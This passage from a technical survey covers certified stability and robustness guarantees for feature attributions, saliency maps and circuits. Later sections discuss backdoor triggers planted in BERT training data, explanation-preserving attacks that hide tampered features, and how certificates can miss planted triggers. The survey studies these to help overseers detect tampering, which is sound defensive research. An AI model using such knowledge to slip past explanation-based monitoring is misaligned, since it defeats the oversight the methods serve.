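| 0.25 | 2 | 66.3% | 39.8% |

Guaranteeing that the prediction stays the same when at most two features are added thus lowers the image classifier's accuracy by 23 percentage points and the text classifier's by more than half. Xue and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small, except for ResNet50, an older convolutional network, whose accuracy fell the most. The findings may differ partly because Xue and colleagues fine-tuned their classifiers on masked inputs, while the draft used off-the-shelf classifiers.

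### Estimating the stability rate by sampling

Jin and colleagues dropped both the proof about every addition and the smoothed model. Their Stability Certification Algorithm (SCA) estimates the stability rate of the original model:

1. Choose a radius r and draw N masks uniformly from Δᵣ(α). In practice this means drawing the number of added features first, with larger numbers weighted by how many sets of that size exist, and then picking the features at random.
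2. Run the model on the N masked inputs.
3. Report the share of runs that gave the same prediction as α.

By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent samples, the estimate is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ if

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

It takes 150 samples to estimate how often the prediction stays the same when features are added, with an error of at most 0.1 and 90 per cent confidence. That number doesn't depend on the size of the model, the number of features or the radius. In the draft's worked example, the prediction stayed the same in 96.7 per cent of 150 samples with up to four added patches, so the true rate is at least 86.7 per cent with 90 per cent confidence.

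The stability rate can distinguish explanations that look alike. In one example from DebugML, LIME and SHAP select largely the same patches of a picture, but at radius 2 the stability rate is 0.37 for LIME's selection and 0.76 for SHAP's.

Jin and colleagues also offer a stricter test, which an explanation passes only if none of the samples changes the prediction. If more than a share ε of the additions change it, the chance that N samples all miss them is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. Keeping this chance below δ requires

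N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

For ε = δ = 0.1, the test requires 22 samples. Passing it shows, with 90 per cent confidence, that at most 10 per cent of the possible additions change the prediction. This is weaker than hard stability, which requires that none do, although Jin and colleagues present the test as a way to certify hard stability. In their experiments they drew 150 samples for this test as well, which lowers the bound only to about 1.5 per cent.

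### One patch that always changes the answer

Take an image of 196 patches, of which an explanation selects 49, and a radius of 3. There are 147 unselected patches, so the number of possible additions, counting the empty one, is

1 + 147 + 10,731 + 518,665 = 529,544

Suppose that one of the 147 patches changes the prediction whenever it joins the mask, alone or with others, and that no other patch has any effect. That one patch appears in 1 + 146 + 10,585 = 10,732 of the additions, or about 2 per cent, so the stability rate is 98 per cent even though the explanation isn't hard stable at radius 1, let alone radius 3.

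The strict test would probably miss the patch, because the chance that 22 random additions all leave it out is about 64 per cent. With 150 samples, the chance is still about 5 per cent. Taking more samples is not a practical way to find rarer exceptions. If only one of the 529,544 additions changed the prediction, random sampling would need about 1.2 million runs to find it with 90 per cent probability, more than twice as many as trying each addition once.

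For small radii, an overseer can test every possible addition of features. At radius 1 this takes 147 model runs, slightly fewer than the 150 samples, and shows for certain whether hard stability holds for the original model, without smoothing. It would find the patch in this example. Radius 3 takes half a million runs, which may be practical for one important decision, and radius 5 takes more than 550 million.

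A stability rate of 98 per cent does not protect against someone who chooses which patch to add. Jin and colleagues call their certificates statistical rather than adversarial and warn that this may not be enough in some high-stakes settings.

### Which attributions were more stable

The main experiments used 2,000 ImageNet photographs, two for each class, each split into 196 patches. Jin and colleagues tested a Vision Transformer and two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and ResNet18. For text, they ran RoBERTa on 10,653 tweets from six classification tasks and treated each token (a word or part of one) as a feature. They compared the top quarter of features according to LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and MFABA (another gradient-based method) with a random quarter.

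On images, LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates, followed by the two gradient-based methods, and all four did better than random selection. One likely reason for LIME and SHAP's lead is that they score features by switching them on and off, and the stability rate also measures the effects of such changes. On RoBERTa, the methods' stability rates were hard to tell apart.

All the explanations in this comparison select a quarter of the features. This matters because larger selections had higher stability rates in the draft's experiments with ResNet18, so a method could improve its rate by selecting more of the image. Jin and colleagues note that the results also depend on how one masks features, and they tried only square patches.

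Xue and colleagues had earlier compared attribution methods differently, adding features in order of their scores until the smoothed model was consistent and stable with radius 1 in both directions. SHAP tended to need the fewest features and plain gradients the most, but the curves were so close that Xue and colleagues don't consider the result decisive. In Jin and colleagues' plots, the certified radii from MuS also barely differ between methods.

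Jin and colleagues' curves for MuS and SCA measure different things. A point on a MuS curve is the share of images for which a proof covers every addition up to that radius, while a point on an SCA curve is a rate estimated from samples. Jin and colleagues report that SCA gives stronger guarantees, and its curves extend to much larger radii, up to about 100 added patches. However, a MuS certificate for two patches rules out the single bad patch in the example above, and a high stability rate at radius 100 doesn't.

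Stability rates at large radii are also less informative than they seem. A uniform draw from all additions of up to 100 patches nearly always adds between 55 and 90 of the 147, because far more sets fall in that range than outside it. The stability rate at radius 100 therefore mostly describes what happens when about half of the missing patches are restored. An explanation could score well even if adding most single patches changed the prediction. Jin and colleagues mention a stricter alternative that computes a separate rate for each number of added features and reports the lowest, which would reveal the failure at radius 1.

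### Mild smoothing

SCA works without smoothing, but Jin and colleagues found that mild smoothing, by which they mean λ of at least 0.5, often raises the stability rate. MuS certifies almost nothing in that range.

Their explanation starts from the fact that, for a fixed input, a model's score depends only on the mask. One can write it as a sum of terms, one for each set of features, that count only when the whole set is present. With a, b and t now standing for whether the mask includes each feature, the toy filter's approval score on P is

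t + ab − abt

A random mask keeps all m features of a set with probability λᵐ, so smoothing multiplies the set's term by λᵐ:

λt + λ²ab − λ³abt

Terms that combine many features shrink the most. According to the draft, such combinations cause much of the instability.

Jin and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on the stability rate. Let γ be the distance between the model's score and the decision boundary, and let Q measure the total size of the terms that the added features can switch on. The stability rate is at least 1 − Q/γ for the original model and at least 1 − λQ/γ for the smoothed model. If the bound for the original model were 80 per cent, smoothing with λ = 0.5 would raise it to 90 per cent.

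Their formula for Q counts only terms made up entirely of added features and leaves out those that combine an added feature with a selected one. For example, if a filter approves only when a = 1 and b = 1, and the mask is {a}, the formula gives Q = 0. That would mean perfect stability, yet adding b changes the answer. Counting the mixed terms repairs the bound, because smoothing also shrinks each of them by at least a factor of λ.

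The repaired bound applies only to the guaranteed minimum rate, so the actual rate may fall while the minimum rises. It also uses the same γ for both models, although smoothing usually moves scores closer to the boundary. For example, smoothing with λ = 0.5 lowers the toy filter's approval score on P from 1 to 0.625, which reduces its distance from a threshold of 0.5 from 0.5 to 0.125.

In experiments on 200 photographs and 200 tweets of at least 40 tokens, smoothing generally raised the stability rate. The two ResNets gained the most, and RoBERTa gained more than the Vision Transformer. In the draft, more smoothing didn't always increase stability. The masks were random quarters of the input, not the output of an attribution method, so the results show that smoothed models react less to extra features in general, but not how much more stable smoothing would make an explanation from LIME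 or SHAP.

According to the draft's figures, even mild smoothing (λ = 0.5) lowers accuracy by 8 percentage points for the Vision Transformer and 11 for RoBERTa. An overseer assessing a model already in use should run SCA on the unsmoothed model, because the higher stability rate applies to the smoothed one.

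## Certificates that the map does not change under small input edits

Small changes to an input can alter a saliency map substantially while the prediction stays the same. A robustness certificate proves that the map, or a stated part of it, stays the same under every change below a given size. Stability rates, by contrast, describe what happens to the prediction as parts of the input are restored.

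Most of these proofs measure a change by its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values. If the values run from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white is a change of √3, or about 1.7, because a pixel has three colour values.

### Overlap between the highest-scoring pixels

Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, developed an early certificate of this kind. It gives a minimum for the top-K overlap, which is the number of the K highest-scoring pixels that are still among the K highest after any change of size up to ρ. They first average the map over noisy copies of the picture, as SmoothGrad does, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Let h₍ᵢ₎ be the i-th highest score in the averaged map, on a scale from 0 to 1. At least i of the top K pixels provably remain if

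Φ(Φ⁻¹(h₍ᵢ₎) − 2ρ/σ) ≥ h₍₂ₖ₋ᵢ₎

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The proof uses the fact that, with Gaussian noise, a change of size ρ to the input moves Φ⁻¹ of any averaged score by at most ρ/σ. The factor of 2 is there because one pixel's score may fall while another's rises.

With K = 100 and i = 80, the condition keeps the first 80 pixels ahead of every pixel ranked 120th or lower. This guarantees that at least 80 of the original top 100 pixels stay in the top 100. If fewer stayed, at least 21 newcomers would have replaced the others. Only 19 of them could come from ranks 101 to 119, so at least one would come from rank 120 or lower. But the first 80 pixels all score at least as high as that newcomer, so they would be in the top 100 too, which contradicts the assumption that fewer than 80 stayed.

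In practice the average comes from a finite sample. With 50 noisy copies, the number usually suggested for SmoothGrad, sampling error alone requires a gap of 0.79 between the two scores on an ImageNet-sized image. With 8,192 copies the required gap falls to about 0.06, but the certificates for ordinary SmoothGrad still guaranteed almost nothing. Levine and colleagues got useful bounds on ImageNet for ρ = 0.03 by turning each noisy copy's map into a top-k mask before averaging. A pixel's averaged score is the share of copies in which it ranked in the top k.

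Training a classifier to resist attacks on its predictions doesn't protect its maps. Levine and colleagues attacked the maps of two classifiers that recognise digits, one trained this way and one ordinary. On average, 58.5 per cent of the top pixels in the specially trained classifier's maps were still top pixels after the attack, compared with 57.3 per cent for the ordinary classifier.

### A bound on the angle between two maps

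In *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, Wang and Kong (2024) average the map over points drawn uniformly from a ball of radius r around the input. They compare maps by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two maps point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

An edit to the input moves the ball. The averages before and after can differ only because of points that lie in one ball and not the other. If no unsmoothed map has a length above M, the smoothed map h therefore changes by a vector of length at most

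a = M · V_U / V_S

where V_S is the volume of a ball and V_U the volume that exactly one of the two balls covers. Wang and Kong conclude that

cosine similarity ≥ ‖h‖ / √(‖h‖² + a²)

For an ordinary ImageNet classifier, this gives minimum similarities between 0.17 and 0.30, which would still allow the map to change almost completely.

The argument doesn't prove even these low figures. The formula is correct when the change is at right angles to the map, but a change that also shortens the map can turn it further than the formula allows. The function f(x) = −|x| is a counterexample. Its slope is 1 to the left of zero and −1 to the right. With r = 1, the smoothed slope is 1 at x = −1 and −1 at x = 1, so the similarity between the two maps is −1, while the formula gives a lower bound of 0.45.

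The true worst case is √(1 − a²/‖h‖²) when a is smaller than ‖h‖, and there is no guarantee when a is larger. Every bound that Wang and Kong report is below 0.71, which means that a is larger than ‖h‖ and the bound is not guaranteed. They attacked 200,000 digit images for each setting and found no map that broke its bound, but the failure of those attacks does not prove that the bounds hold.

### Certifying each pixel

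A single overlap or similarity figure doesn't show which parts of a map are reliable. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, therefore certify every pixel separately:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the picture and compute the attribution map.
2. Mark the top K per cent of the pixels with 1 and all others with 0.
3. Do this for 100 noisy copies and count how often each pixel gets each mark.
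4. Certify a pixel as important or unimportant if the counts show, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that it gets that mark with a probability above a threshold τ. Otherwise abstain and colour the pixel grey.

The certified radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ)

Their standard settings are σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75. Since Φ⁻¹(0.75) is 0.674, the radius is 0.15 × 0.674 = 0.10. The formula follows from the same property of Gaussian noise. A change of size R lowers Φ⁻¹ of the pixel's vote share by at most R/σ, which is just enough to bring a share of 75 per cent down to 50, so the majority stays the same within the radius. The share may still drop below 75 per cent, so an important pixel can turn grey but can't become unimportant.

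A radius of 0.10 is very small. A standard ImageNet picture has 224 × 224 pixels and 150,528 colour values, which ordinary image files store in steps of 1/255. If the noise is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, changing every value by one step is a change of about 1.5, fifteen times the radius. Re-saving the picture in a compressed format would probably exceed the radius, as would any visible sticker.

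A typical noisy copy is almost 600 times as far from the original picture as the edge of the certified region. The certified map therefore describes what the attribution method usually marks on noisy pictures, which may differ from what it marks on the original.

A stricter threshold gives a larger radius but needs more copies. At τ = 0.95 the radius would be 0.25, but Anani and colleagues could certify no pixels at that threshold, because 100 copies are too few to certify any. A pixel whose true share is exactly 95 per cent gets all 100 votes about 0.6 per cent of the time, so even a unanimous vote doesn't give 99.9 per cent confidence.

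Certification can also require a lot of computation. RISE covers the picture with random masks and scores each pixel by the model's confidence when that pixel is visible. Anani and colleagues used 6,000 masks per map, so certifying one picture takes 600,000 model runs. Joe-Wong and Moura (2026) note that sampling for each input already undermines the use of smoothed classifiers in real-time systems. Certifying a map takes even more computation because it requires a map for every sampled copy of the input.

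### Which maps earned certificates

Anani and colleagues compared 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers (four convolutional networks and a Vision Transformer), using 100 images. They computed each map both at the input and at the network's last spatial layer, where a coarse grid of activations corresponds to regions of the image.

At the input, RISE had the largest share of certified pixels at every radius tested. LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) came second. It passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the neurons at each layer. The gradient-based methods, including Integrated Gradients and plain gradients, had almost no certified pixels. Maps from the last layer were more stable for nearly every method, probably because a coarse map has less detail for noise to disturb. More noise increased the radius to 0.17 or 0.22 but reduced the certified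 share for most methods.

To test whether the certified pixels were in the right place, Anani and colleagues joined four pictures of different classes into a two-by-two grid and asked for an explanation of one class. The localisation score is the share of the pixels certified as important that lie in the correct quarter:

localisation = certified important pixels in the correct quarter / certified important pixels in the whole grid

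Random marks would score about 25 per cent. With K = 10 per cent, RISE, LRP and Occlusion (which slides a grey patch over the picture and records the change in output) scored nearly perfectly at the input. CAM and Grad-CAM, which weight the activations by how much they contribute to the class, also scored nearly perfectly at the last layer.

The two measures often disagreed. At the input with a radius of 0.10, plain gradients had the best localisation score of all the methods, but almost none of their pixels were certified, so the score is based on very few. At the last layer of the convolutional networks, plain gradients and a variant called guided backpropagation had the highest certified shares but localised no better than chance. Their maps at that layer showed an almost constant grid pattern, which Anani and colleagues attribute to the networks' max-pooling step.

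### A frame around every picture

The grid pattern is close to the extreme case of a map that has nothing to do with the model. Suppose an attribution method always marks the outermost six pixels on every side of a picture, whatever the picture or the model. This frame covers about 10 per cent of an ImageNet picture. The method marks the same pixels on every noisy copy, so every vote is unanimous and every pixel is certified. More noise doesn't change the votes, so σ can be arbitrarily large, and R grows with it. The certified share is therefore 100 per cent at any radius.

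The proof is valid, but a smoothing certificate can't show whether a map is stable because the model is stable or because the map doesn't depend on the model. As *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains for classifiers, the certificate depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes under noise, which is also why it works for any model. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn that users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness from certified classifiers can themselves create security risks. An overseer who assumes that a certified map is correct would be making this kind of mistake.

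The localisation test would catch the frame, because a frame around the whole grid has a quarter of its pixels in each picture. It wouldn't catch a separate object detector that outlines the requested object without querying the model under review. Such outlines could be stable and perfectly placed, even if the model recognised the object by its background.

A more direct test is to change the model and see whether the map changes too. Yeh and colleagues replaced the final layer of an image classifier with random weights and compared the maps from before and after. When they ignored the signs of the scores, as is often done in heatmaps, the rank correlation between the two maps was 0.57 for plain gradients and 0.62 for SmoothGrad. The frame would be identical before and after.

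### When smoothing makes a map more faithful

Smoothing a map can also make it more accurate. Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with a function of two features, a and b, that rises with a alone over one stretch, with b alone over the next, and so on. When a is 20, raising b from 11.9 to 15.9 increases the output from 16 to 18. Yet the gradient at (20, 11.9) is (1, 0), so b appears not to matter, and at (20, 12.1) the gradient is (0, 1). Averaged over a large area, the gradient is about (½, ½). This average hardly varies from point to point, and it correctly predicts the increase of 2.

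They also prove a general bound on infidelity, their measure of how badly a map predicts the effect of altering the input:

infidelity of the smoothed map ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) · average infidelity of the nearby maps

C₂ is at most 1 and is small when the errors of nearby maps point in opposite directions, so averaging cancels them. C₁ measures how much the model's response to the alterations varies between nearby inputs, relative to the size of the maps' errors. If the model responds in nearly the same way throughout the neighbourhood, C₁ is small and smoothing mostly removes noise. The bound applies only if C₁ is below ¼.

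In their experiments, smoothing usually reduced both infidelity and max-sensitivity, which is the furthest the map moves under small changes to the input. The gains in stability were often much larger than the gains in accuracy:

| Map | Max-sensitivity before / after smoothing | Infidelity before / after smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, digits | 0.56 / 0.28 | 2.38 / 1.89 |
| Gradient, ImageNet | 1.16 / 0.59 | 0.25 / 0.24 |
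| Integrated Gradients, ImageNet | 0.93 / 0.48 | 0.24 / 0.23 |
| Guided backpropagation, ImageNet | 1.09 / 0.41 | 0.15 / 0.15 |

On ImageNet, smoothing made the maps about twice as stable but barely more faithful. The most faithful ImageNet map in the comparison was also the least stable, with an infidelity of 0.04 and a max-sensitivity of 1.33. Its low infidelity is expected, because Yeh and colleagues designed it to minimise infidelity, but it shows that a map can be both faithful and unstable.

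Smoothing doesn't always make maps more stable either. Wang and Kong attacked maps from Integrated Gradients and measured how well the pixels kept their order. Smoothing raised the rank correlation from 0.17 to 0.38 on an ordinary classifier, but lowered it from 0.51 to 0.45 on one trained to keep its attributions stable. Wang and Kong attribute the difference from Yeh and colleagues' findings to that study's use of distances between maps instead of rankings.

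However, enough smoothing guarantees stability. Wang and Kong note that as the radius of the ball grows without limit, the smoothed maps of any two inputs become the same. The map then describes the average over all inputs, so an overseer can't learn anything from it about a particular input.

### Should an honest map stay the same?

A small edit to the input can change the reasons for the model's output, and an accurate map then has to change too. Robustness certificates count every change in the map as a failure, including these. Yeh and colleagues themselves note that some explanations may be sensitive because the model is.

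A variant of the toy filter shows what can go wrong. Its features are numbers between 0 and 1, and a and b count as present above 0.5. The trigger works only if t lies between 0.48 and 0.52. On the input (0, 1, 1, 0.5), the check on a fails, and the filter approves only because of t. A simple attribution method marks a feature if setting it to zero changes the decision. On this input, it correctly marks only t.

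Smoothing this map with σ = 0.15 adds noise that pushes t out of its narrow range on 89 per cent of the copies. The filter rejects those copies with or without t, so the method doesn't mark t on them. With enough copies, the vote passes the 75 per cent threshold and certifies t as unimportant for all inputs within 0.10. The certificate is correct about the smoothed map, but t is the only reason the filter approves the original input. C₁ is meant to detect such cases, since the filter's response to removing t differs sharply between neighbouring inputs.

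The smoothed map would be less misleading if the trigger worked for every t above 0.5. At t = 0.7, about 91 per cent of the noisy copies would still contain the trigger, and the vote would certify t as important. An overseer can therefore trust a certified map more when the noise rarely changes the model's prediction. The overseer can easily check this by running the model on the same noisy copies and counting how often it makes the original prediction. In the narrow-trigger example, it would do so only 11 per cent of the time, a clear sign that the smoothed map explains some other behaviour.

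### Circuits that survive changes to the examples

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of vote to the inside of a network. A circuit is the part of a network that accounts for some behaviour. Researchers usually search for one using a concept dataset, which is a set of examples of that behaviour, such as photographs of crocodiles. Swapping a few examples for equally good ones can change the circuit they find. The proofs for Hadad and colleagues' verified circuits don't address this problem, because they concern how a given circuit behaves on altered inputs.

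The method deletes each example with probability p, runs any circuit-finding algorithm on what is left and repeats this 1,000 times. A component is certified as part of the circuit if the algorithm includes it with a probability above τ, and as outside the circuit if the algorithm excludes it that often. The method abstains on all other components and leaves them out. The certificate covers up to r edits of the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example:

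r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

The probability that all r edited examples are deleted is pʳ, and in that case the edits have no effect on the algorithm. The edits can therefore lower a component's vote share by at most 1 − pʳ, so the majority is safe if τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least ½. Solving for r gives the formula. As with pixels, edits within the radius can turn a certified component into an abstention but can't reverse the majority.

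For image classifiers, Anani and colleagues used 50 pictures per class, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives log 0.55 / log 0.6 = 1.17, so the radius is one edit. On ResNet-101, a convolutional network, the best certified circuits kept 34 per cent of the components and recognised their class in 95 per cent of the ImageNet pictures. The best ordinary circuits kept 70 per cent and recognised 83 per cent. On ImageNet-A, photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, the certified circuits reached 94 per cent and the ordinary ones 60 per cent. On a Vision Transformer, the two kinds of circuit differed by at most about two percentage points.

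These accuracies don't measure faithfulness. The full ResNet-101 recognises only 7 per cent of the ImageNet-A pictures, so a circuit that recognises 94 per cent is not reproducing what the network does. Each circuit is also scored only on pictures of its own class, so the crocodile circuit would score 100 per cent if it answered "crocodile" to every picture.

The language results avoid this problem because the correct answer varies from prompt to prompt. On GPT-2 Small, an early language model, one task was to complete sentences such as "Rachel gave a drink to" with the right name. The certified circuit solved all the test prompts with 13 per cent of the connections between components, while the ordinary circuit needed 30 per cent. On a task about which year comes later, the certified circuit needed 1 per cent and the ordinary circuit 4 per cent. Certification also takes little compute. For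 image circuits, storing each example's scores made 1,000 runs take only 2.4 times as long as one.

The certified radii for language go up to 59 edits, but the dataset has only 100 prompts. Someone could replace 59 of them with examples of a different task, and the guarantee would still apply. A circuit that represents the original task should change in that case.

The large radius comes from deleting 99 per cent of the prompts, which leaves an average of one per run and none in 37 per cent of runs. Under the published procedure, a connection can then receive more than 95 per cent of the votes only if the algorithm also selects it from an empty dataset. The image experiments suggest that collecting more examples is a sounder way to reach large radii. With 1,000 pictures per class, certified circuits with a radius of 59 still outperformed ordinary ones.

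Anani and colleagues see it as an advantage that the method removes unreliable cues. The neurons it left out of the circuit for digital watches responded mostly to hands and wrists. But if the network uses wrists to recognise watches, an overseer needs to know that. The method would leave out a planted trigger in the same way. If one of the 50 pictures contained the trigger, that picture would appear in only 40 per cent of the runs. A component that the algorithm selects only because of that picture could get at most 40 per cent of the votes, far below the 95 per cent needed to enter the certified circuit.

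## A guarantee that tampered features appear in the explanation

When someone alters an input to change a model's answer, an overseer wants the explanation to change too and show which features were altered. In what Wang and Jia (2026) call an explanation-preserving attack, the attacker changes the answer while making the altered features look unimportant in the explanation. In *EnsembleSHAP*, they set out to prove a limit on this attack. Certificates that cover attribution maps only when the prediction stays the same don't apply, because this attack changes the prediction.

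### Voting over small groups of features

The guarantee covers only classifiers built by the random subspace method, which smooths a base model by random masking. Each masked copy of the input keeps a random group of exactly k of its d features. The base model classifies each copy, and a majority vote determines the prediction.

EnsembleSHAP computes its scores from the votes already cast. Each group that voted for the winning class shares its credit equally among its k members, so the score of feature i is

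αᵢ = (1/k) · P(a random group contains i and votes for the winning class)

This equals 1/d times the winning class's vote share among the groups that contain i. Running LIME or a Shapley method on the vote itself might take a million runs of the base model, with 1,000 altered copies of the input and 1,000 groups for each copy. EnsembleSHAP needs no extra runs and takes about 0.03 seconds.

The toy filter rejects Q = (1, 0, 1, 0). Suppose t changes from 0 to 1. Of the four groups of three features, the three that contain t vote "approve" and {a, b, c} votes "reject", so "approve" wins 3 to 1. The trigger t is in all three winning groups and scores 3/12 = 1/4. Each other feature is in two of them and scores 2/12 = 1/6.

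The four scores add up to 3/4, the vote share of "approve". Wang and Jia prove that the scores always add up to the winning class's vote share and that they rank the features in the same order as the vote's Shapley values. For these Shapley values, v(S) is the winning class's share when all groups come from S, or the share expected from guessing if S has fewer than k features. In the example, the Shapley values are 5/16 for t and −1/48 for each of the others.

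The scores don't satisfy the dummy axiom. The filter doesn't use c, yet c scores 1/6, the same as a and b. An overseer can therefore use the ranking but can't treat a positive score as evidence that the model uses a feature.

### The certified detection size

Suppose an attacker changes at most T features of a clean input and flips the vote to another class. The overseer looks at the e features with the highest scores for the new class. The certified detection size is the largest r for which at least r of the changed features must be on that list, whichever features the attacker changed and whatever new values they chose.

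The toy example shows why such a guarantee is possible. On Q all four groups vote "reject". A single changed feature is in only three groups, so "approve" can win 3 to 1 only if all three switch. The changed feature is then in all three groups that vote "approve", while every other feature is in two of them, so the changed feature ranks first. This argument holds regardless of how the filter works.

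The general proof compares two bounds. Let Δ be the gap between the original class's vote share and the new class's share on the clean input. To overtake, the proof reasons, the new class has to gain at least Δ/2. Every group that switches contains a changed feature, which receives 1/k of the group's credit, so the changed features' scores rise by at least Δ/(2k) in total. An unchanged feature can gain only through groups that it shares with a changed one. Call the most it can gain this way g. At least one changed feature is then on the list if

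(1/T) · (Δ/(2k) + L) ≥ αₑ + g

where L is the sum of the T lowest scores for the new class on the clean input and αₑ is the e-th highest. The left side is a minimum for the average score of the changed features after the attack. The right side is the most that the weakest of e unchanged features could reach. If the left side is larger, unchanged features can't fill the whole list. Similar inequalities cover larger values of r. Since vote shares and scores come from a sample of groups, Wang and Jia put confidence bounds in their place, with 99 per cent confidence by default.

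The step that gives the new class a gain of Δ/2 fails with more than two classes, because the original class can also lose votes to a third class. Suppose there are ten features in groups of one, with five votes for class A, four for B and one for C. An attacker changes two of A's features to vote for C. A and C now have three votes each, so B wins with its original four. Both changed features score zero for B. For T = 2 and e = 5, the theorem guarantees that at least one of them is on the list. But the four features that voted for B take the first four places, and the other six tie for fifth at zero, so the list may include neither changed feature.

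With two classes, every vote that A loses goes to B, but this step of the proof is still exact only for a single changed feature. A group that contains several changed features may switch away from B, which lowers all their scores at once, and the proof doesn't subtract these losses. The idea behind the theorem is sound, but the bound needs to be corrected before an overseer relies on its numbers.

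### When the guarantee applies

An overseer who receives only the altered input can't compute r, because Δ and the scores in the inequality belong to the clean version. But the overseer can compute r for many clean test inputs and use the results as a forecast. The overseer also can't tell from the list whether anyone has tampered with the input, because the list always has e entries. If T = 1 and e = 10, at least nine of the ten listed features have not been tampered with.

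The theorem assumes a limit on the number of changed features and a fixed d, so it covers replacing words but not inserting them. Like other proofs about smoothed models, it applies to the vote, not the base model.

The argument applies to any two inputs that differ in at most T features and get different answers, whether or not an attacker made the change, so it could also expose a trigger that a user typed by accident. If a model misbehaves on ordinary requests of every kind, no small change to a request restores good behaviour, so there is no second input to compare and the guarantee doesn't apply. It also doesn't help with P = (1, 1, 1, 1), which the toy filter approves with or without the trigger. All four groups of three vote "approve" there, and t and c both score 1/4.

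### Certified detection rates

Wang and Jia divide r by T to get a certified detection rate, the share of changed features guaranteed to appear in the explanation, and average it over test inputs. For images, they fine-tuned DINO, a pretrained vision model, and used square patches as features. They used 10,000 groups of patches per image, each containing 5 per cent of the image's patches, and the explanation listed the top 5 per cent.

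| Dataset | Accuracy of the vote | T = 1 | T = 3 | T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72% | 90% | 77% | 64% |
| ImageNette | 94% | 96% | 89% | 84% |
| ImageNet-100 | 70% | 86% | 74% | 63% |

All three datasets have at least ten classes, so these rates depend on the faulty step. The rates also count pictures that no attacker could have flipped. One patch is in 5 per cent of the groups, so changing it can take at most 5 points from the leading class and give 5 to a rival. If the gap was above 10 points, the vote can't flip, and a guarantee about what happens when it does is trivially true. The formula still tends to give such pictures a perfect rate, because a wide gap makes the inequality easy to satisfy.

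The overlap is worst when the aim is to catch every changed patch. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 256 patches of the size used, which makes groups of about 13. The formula can certify that all five changed patches are on the list only if the gap is at least 43 points. Five patches can overturn a gap of at most 46, so the attack would have failed anyway on nearly every picture with a perfect score at T = 5. Such pictures probably account for much of ImageNette's 84 per cent. A rate averaged only over pictures that can be flipped would be more useful. Cullen and colleagues list the lack of clear criteria for evaluating certification schemes among the field's shortcomings, and practitioners would need such criteria here.

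For text, Wang and Jia put 20 per cent of the words in each group. The certified rate rose with the length of the list and fell with the number of words the attacker could change. Drawing more groups or putting fewer words in each raised it considerably, while the confidence level made little difference. Smaller groups help because a changed word shares its credit with fewer others. When each group has only one word, a word's score rises from zero to the maximum of 1/d if changing it switches its group's vote to the new class.

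### Finding planted and substituted words

The experiments with real attacks don't depend on the theorem. Wang and Jia fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, as the base model for three tasks: judging sentences from film reviews (SST-2), judging whole reviews (IMDb) and sorting news items by topic (AG-News). In the backdoor attack, they added the meaningless word "cf" to a tenth of the training texts, then inserted it three times into each test text. The attack succeeded on 92 to 100 per cent of the texts. In the other attack, they replaced words with synonyms until the answer changed. This took an average of 2.5 replacements for SST-2, 11 for AG-News and 14 for IMDb.

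They then measured recall, the share of the inserted or substituted words that each method had among its top ten:

| Attack and dataset | Shapley | LIME | EnsembleSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger, SST-2 | 99% | 50% | 100% |
| Trigger, IMDb | 61% | 9% | 93% |
| Trigger, AG-News | 94% | 28% | 98% |
| Synonyms, SST-2 | 86% | 57% | 84% |
| Synonyms, IMDb | 24% | 6% | 29% |
| Synonyms, AG-News | 52% | 26% | 53% |

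The trigger result on IMDb is the most impressive, because ten words are a small part of a full review. Even with five words listed, EnsembleSHAP found 89 per cent of the triggers on IMDb, while Shapley values found 49 per cent. SST-2 sentences have about 21 words, so a list of ten covers nearly half the sentence, and LIME's 50 per cent on that dataset is close to chance. Substituted words were harder to find than triggers. On IMDb, the attacker had replaced only about a third of the ten words listed.

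Wang and Jia also deleted the top-ranked words and counted how often the vote changed, which they call faithfulness. These are the figures for deleting 10 per cent of the words:

| Input | Dataset | Shapley | LIME | EnsembleSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | SST-2 | 32% | 12.5% | 36.5% |
| Unaltered | IMDb | 30% | 6% | 60% |
| Unaltered | AG-News | 15% | 2% | 17.5% |
| With trigger | SST-2 | 38% | 8% | 40% |
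| With trigger | IMDb | 52% | 12% | 81% |
| With trigger | AG-News | 72.5% | 20.5% | 73.5% |
| With synonyms | SST-2 | 60% | 10% | 68% |
| With synonyms | IMDb | 84.5% | 28% | 98% |
| With synonyms | AG-News | 85% | 20% | 90.5% |

EnsembleSHAP leads in every row, but the comparison favours it. To save computation, Wang and Jia ran Shapley values and LIME on the base model, then tested all the explanations on the vote, which is a different classifier. Exact Shapley values of the vote would have tied with EnsembleSHAP, since the two rank features in the same order and the test uses only the ranking. The table does support the claim that an explanation of the base model can be a poor explanation of the vote, especially for long texts.

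Some other methods came closer to EnsembleSHAP despite the same disadvantage. In a separate comparison, ContextCite, which attributes a language model's output to parts of its context, changed the vote on 56 per cent of unaltered IMDb reviews, against 60 per cent for EnsembleSHAP.

Importance scores can also feed a separate detector. In *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, Tuck and Verma rank words with importance heuristics, mask the top ones and use the resulting changes in the model's internal representation of the text to detect tampering. Unlike a list of e suspected features, this kind of detector can classify an input as clean.

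### Harmful prompts

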